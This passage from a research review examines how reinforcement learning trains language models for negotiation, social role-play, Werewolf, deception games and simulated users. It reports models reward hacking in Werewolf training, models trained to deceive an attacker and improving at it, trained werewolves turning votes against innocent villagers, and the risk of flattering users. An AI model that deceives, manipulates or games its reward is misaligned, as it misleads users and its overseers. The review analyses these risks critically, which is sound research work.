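| Always holds out for £85 | 85p | £42.50 | £4.25 |
| Finds out the limit | 55 + 30p | £70.00 | £56.50 |

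Finding out the limit is worth £15 per buyer when the two kinds of buyer are equally common, but only £1.50 when one buyer in 20 has the higher limit. In the second case, if the third seller's questions drive away even 3 buyers in 100, she would do better to settle for £55 every time. A reward for outcomes can therefore also teach a fixed style that works on most partners, especially if the training partners are similar.

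Something like this can happen in practice. After reinforcement learning, the small models in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) deliberated less in private and used more phrases such as "final offer" and "non-negotiable", though their language was generally courteous. A seller can be polite and firm in this way without knowing anything about the buyer. However, the models also became more selective about concessions, so their behaviour wasn't entirely fixed.

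*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) points out that outcome rewards also reinforce lucky guesses. To address this, the paper has the agent state its beliefs as it goes and rewards those that fit the evidence so far.

The best support for the incentive argument comes from a game of deception in *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026). One model, the defender, protects a fact, such as which team Diana works in. Another model, the attacker, may already know part of the answer, such as that she works in the Operations division, and asks questions to learn the rest. The defender has to convince the attacker of a false answer without knowing what the attacker already knows. No single lie is sure to work, because an attacker who knows Diana works in Operations will stop trusting a defender who places her in another division.

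Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a defender, rewarding it only for fooling an attacker. In games where the attacker had prior knowledge, the defender's accuracy in estimating that knowledge rose from 13 to 35 percent. The trained defenders learned to ask questions that revealed what the attacker knew. But they had instructions to write down an estimate of the attacker's beliefs before each reply, so training improved an estimate they already had to make. A model without those instructions might not have started making one.

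### Imitating successful conversations

An early method kept the conversations that went well and trained a model to imitate them. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 100 social tasks in the role-play environment SOTOPIA for each round of training. Models played each task with 10 pairs of characters, and GPT-4 rated how well each character achieved its goal. Mistral-7B learned first from highly rated conversations that GPT-4 had held with itself, and then from its own highest-rated conversations.

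These are the average scores for achieving goals on 14 hard tasks, from 0 to 10:

| Rated by | GPT-4 as the player | Trained Mistral-7B as the player |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.71 |
| People | 5.25 | 4.29 |

In GPT-4's ratings, the trained Mistral model almost matched GPT-4 itself, but in human ratings it was still nearly a full point behind. GPT-4 scored both models higher than people did, by 1.4 points for Mistral and only 0.6 for itself. Training had evidently taught Mistral partly to behave in ways that GPT-4 scores highly.

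People rated the trained model much higher than the original on two scales, by 1.9 points for its effect on the relationship and 2.1 points for believability. But their rating for gaining new information fell by 0.1. A model that had learned to find out what its partner wanted should probably have improved on that scale too, so these ratings suggest that the model's manners improved more than its understanding of its partner. The researchers did not measure what the model believed about its partner, which was always GPT-3.5 in the tests.

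Testing on new partners remained rare after this. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) noted that three earlier projects had tested their agents only on SOTOPIA and its hard tasks. *Sotopia-RL* (2025), which trains a model with a separate reward for each utterance, lists conversations with people as future work.

### One model in every role

Go programs became superhuman by playing against themselves. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea, called self-play, to conversation. In its method, OMAR, copies of one model play all the participants. Each copy sees the shared conversation and its own role, all speak at the same time, and each receives a reward at the end.

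#### Dividing the credit

A reward for a whole conversation doesn't show which remark led to it. GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question, doesn't solve this problem because the parallel outputs come from different participants, and a buyer's score, for example, is a poor baseline for a seller's.

OMAR instead uses PPO, an older method in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict the final reward. It treats each turn as one step. If Vₜ is the critic's prediction at turn t, then, leaving out a discount for distant rewards, the turn's advantage is

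Aₜ = (Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ) + λAₜ₊₁.

At the last turn, the actual reward takes the place of Vₜ₊₁, and nothing follows it. The constant λ determines how much of a later success goes back to earlier turns. In this invented sale, the final reward is 8 and λ is 0.5:

| Turn | Seller's remark | Prediction | Change | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mocks the buyer's first offer | 4 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | Apologises and asks about her budget | 3 | +3 | +4 |
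| 3 | Names a price that she accepts | 6 | +2 | +2 |

OMAR then treats each turn's advantage as a reward at the end of that turn and repeats the calculation for the tokens within it. Standard PPO passes the final reward back through every token of the conversation, so its advantage estimates become less reliable as conversations get longer.

The first row shows a remaining problem. Mocking the buyer lowered the expected reward, but the remark still gets a positive advantage because the sale ended well, so training will make it more likely.

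#### Compromises and werewolves

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,200 SOTOPIA conversations, with GPT-5's ratings as the reward. They then had the trained model talk to the version without this training in 100 conversations. The trained model scored moderately higher than its partner on the scales used in training and much higher on new scales, especially the one for seeking compromise. It also scored higher than the *Sotopia-RL* model, which they tested the same way.

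In one example, a seller wants $2.00 per pound for her apples and the buyer wants to pay $1.50. The trained model offers $1.80 for a bulk order, with delivery included. The offer is sensible, but the model could make it without knowing the buyer's real limit. Jiang and colleagues note that the judge gives partial credit for partly achieved goals, which rewards compromise as a general habit. A version of GPT-5 also scored the model on the new scales, so those scores are not a fully independent check.

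They also trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf, a game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and know one another. The others are villagers, who don't know anyone else's role, though some have special powers. After each round of discussion, the players vote to eliminate someone. Players on the winning side received a reward of 1 and those on the losing side received 0, minus a penalty if they were out of the game early.

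When the trained model played the werewolves, their win rate rose from about 55 to 72 percent. But the werewolves already know who is on which side, so they have the least need to work out hidden roles. A higher win rate for the villagers would be better evidence of that skill, but Jiang and colleagues give no such figure.

They report that surviving villagers recognised deception more often than eliminated ones (51 versus 34 percent), and that surviving werewolves concealed their identity more often than eliminated ones (59 versus 35 percent). These figures compare surviving players with eliminated players, not the model before and after training. Survivors may also have had more turns in which to do either.

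#### Reward hacking

Models can earn the reward without playing well, which is called reward hacking. Every game of Werewolf has a winning side, even if all the players talk nonsense, so training reinforces the winners' nonsense. The models often repeated the game's instructions or mixed several languages.

Jiang and colleagues used three remedies:

- The model first imitates good conversations, including games between human experts.
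- GPT-5 checks whether each remark is natural, reasoned and in the right format, and a remark that fails gets no reward for its turn.
- Training stops when too many remarks fail the check or the model's output becomes increasingly random.

Training failed without these measures. Jiang and colleagues' method depends on human examples in Werewolf and on a much stronger model as supervisor, although they say that social intelligence can emerge without human supervision.

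#### Rewarding players for reading others

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, found that training was unreliable when only winning was rewarded. They trained one player at a time against fixed opponents, in six games with hidden roles or information. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. It was steadier in Secret Hitler, averaging about 0.61, perhaps because that game's elections and policies give clearer evidence about who is on which side.

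Rewarding models for identifying the hidden roles worked much better. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at finding the werewolves rose from about 46 to 65 percent. In another experiment, training raised its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.42 to 0.53 when measured after one day of discussion and from 0.34 to 0.75 when measured after three. The larger gain after three days suggests that the model learned to use accumulated evidence, not just to make better first guesses.

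This study measured the model's beliefs about other players, at least as the model stated them. The reward depends on labels, but these take no extra work to collect because the program that assigns the roles already has them. The reported numbers come from training curves, one of which the paper still describes as a placeholder, so they need confirmation on new opponents.

### Simulated users with hidden preferences

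A chatbot's user may want advice or just somebody to listen. *PB-GRPO* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a project from Amazon and the University of Wisconsin, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 128 simulated users with 32 kinds of hidden preference. Four users share each preference but differ in personality and circumstances.

One of them is Yining, a design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She says she feels worn out and that someone is always measuring her against somebody else. She wants the model being trained to listen patiently, and if it gives advice, she gives shorter answers and withdraws. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, plays Yining for up to eight rounds. It also judges the conversation, with access to her hidden preference and a list of what would please or upset her. Its score for the whole conversation, from 0 to 1, is the reward.

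Including users who want opposite things is a good answer to the problem of fixed styles, because no single style can please them all. However, the model apparently sees the user's profile as well as the opening message. Yining's profile includes her wish to talk about feeling worn down rather than hear another list of things to improve, so the model may learn to read her preference from the profile instead of from how she reacts.

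#### Why users are grouped

Ordinary GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that one user. Suppose four conversations with Yining score 0.60, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.61. The differences are tiny and may only reflect the judge's inconsistency, but GRPO turns them into advantages of −1 and +1. PB-GRPO still compares each reward with the user's own average, but takes the standard deviation from all users with the same preference:

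Aᵢ = (rᵢ − user's mean) / group's standard deviation

If the other user in a group of two has scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the shared standard deviation is 0.16. Yining's advantages shrink to about ±0.03, so the model learns little from score differences that are probably noise.

The researchers tested the trained models on 100 new simulated users and counted a conversation as successful if it scored above 0.7:

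| Method | Source of the standard deviation | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | all users in the batch | 38.5% |
| GRPO | one user | 54.6% |
| PB-GRPO | users with the same preference | 63.8% |

Each method was run only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The same model simulated both the old and new users, and the judge was also the same. The researchers did not ask the trained model what each user wanted, and no people took part in the evaluation.

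### Ten simulated years

Conversations in these studies last a few minutes at most, while people learn about one another over years. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentopia*, simulated a society of 100 agents who form relationships and pursue their own goals over 10 years. Each simulated week, the agents make plans, arrange to meet, act and review what happened, as Luo (2026) describes in *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*. They remember earlier weeks through diaries and notes. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger model than those in the other studies.

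A "life reward", designed to mirror human well-being, measures how well each agent's life is going. The researchers use it for rejection sampling, keeping the simulated experiences with high rewards and training the model on them. The filtering in *SOTOPIA-π* is similar, but it is based on a single conversation instead of an agent's life.

One run of the simulation in *Agentopia* takes 13.7 billion tokens and 567,000 calls to the model, or about 11 calls per agent per simulated week. *Agentopia* reports that after training, the model scored 15.6 percent higher on CoSER, a role-playing test, and 23.7 percent higher on the test's measure of how human the characters seem. In the simulation, 24.2 percent more peers respected the trained agents, and 15.9 percent more liked them.

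Better role-playing on a separate test suggests that the training transferred. But a model can play a convincing character without knowing what anyone else thinks, and none of these figures measures how accurately the agents judged one another. An agent's well-being also depends on much besides other people, so the life reward is a rather indirect incentive to understand them. Luo's version, with five agents and an 8-billion-parameter model, ran for about a simulated year. It did not repeat the training, so it can't confirm the gains.

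### Simulated partners and real people

A model trained on simulated people may learn only about the human behavior that the simulator reproduces. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, asked 94 women in India whether they would buy each of three sunscreens, and why. The women's reasons helped predict their willingness to buy. The reasons that language models simulated often sounded plausible but frequently just repeated the product description. A model trained to sell to such simulated customers might never learn to answer objections that the description doesn't suggest.

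Simulated lives can also be repetitive. In *AutoPersonas*, Li (2026) had eight models generate 40 days of events for a character, and 79 to 88 percent of the content repeated the same broad themes. Li's company builds software to reduce this repetition, so it has an interest in the problem, and the test did not include a society like Agentopia's. Still, ten simulated years may be far less varied than ten real ones. According to Li, *Agentopia* also acknowledges that its social feedback comes from AI models, not people.

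One reply is that a training partner needs a hidden goal that varies and affects what it does, but doesn't have to be realistic in every way. Models might then learn to ask questions and revise their first impressions, as the defenders in the deception game did, and this general habit could carry over to new partners. Xiao and colleagues also tried attackers with different instructions from those in training. Across four kinds of attacker and six defence methods, defenders that judged the attacker's knowledge better also fooled it more often, with an average correlation of 0.92.

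But all of those attackers were language models, so what a model learns from them may not help it with people. In the persuasion experiment, for example, learning to question the bot would not necessarily have helped models with real people, because they already persuaded people well without asking such questions.

Human ratings of finished conversations only partly answer the objection. People rated the *SOTOPIA-π* model, and human observers gave the players trained by Zhang and colleagues higher marks for strategy, persuasiveness and social usefulness. But an observer can admire a clever argument that would have annoyed the person it was aimed at. A better test would be to have the trained and untrained models bargain with people who have private price limits.

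### Understanding and influence

Rewards for persuasion, winning votes or closing deals may teach a model to influence people whether or not it understands them, and understanding them may make its influence harder to resist. For instance, agents playing werewolves in OMAR learned to turn votes against innocent villagers. In the bicycle example, the seller who learns most about her buyers also charges one of them £30 more.

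Developers may not be able to avoid this by rewarding only accurate beliefs about other people, because that can also make a model better at deceiving them. In the deception game, when Xiao and colleagues rewarded the defender only for correctly identifying what the attacker knew, its success at fooling the attacker rose from 13 to 41 percent. Rewarding both skills produced about 42 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, with instructions to reason about the attacker's beliefs, reached 34 percent. The defender had instructions to deceive throughout, so the training did not create the intention, but it made the model much better at carrying it out.

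Understanding others and influencing them can be trained separately, however. Zhang and colleagues trained models to identify hidden roles without rewarding them for changing anyone's vote. They trained influence with separate rewards and found that its gains depended more on the exact reward and setting than gains in identifying roles did. Developers can therefore train for understanding alone and test separately whether the model has also become more manipulative.

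*PB-GRPO* rewards the other person's satisfaction, which encourages the model to use its understanding for that person's benefit, but satisfaction at the end of a conversation is an imperfect measure of benefit. Yining wants acknowledgement that she has been trying hard, and giving it seems kind and probably right. But a user who wants to hear that a reckless investment is sound would also be more satisfied if the model agreed. The judge would need information about how things turned out for the user afterwards to tell these cases apart, and an eight-round simulation doesn't include it.
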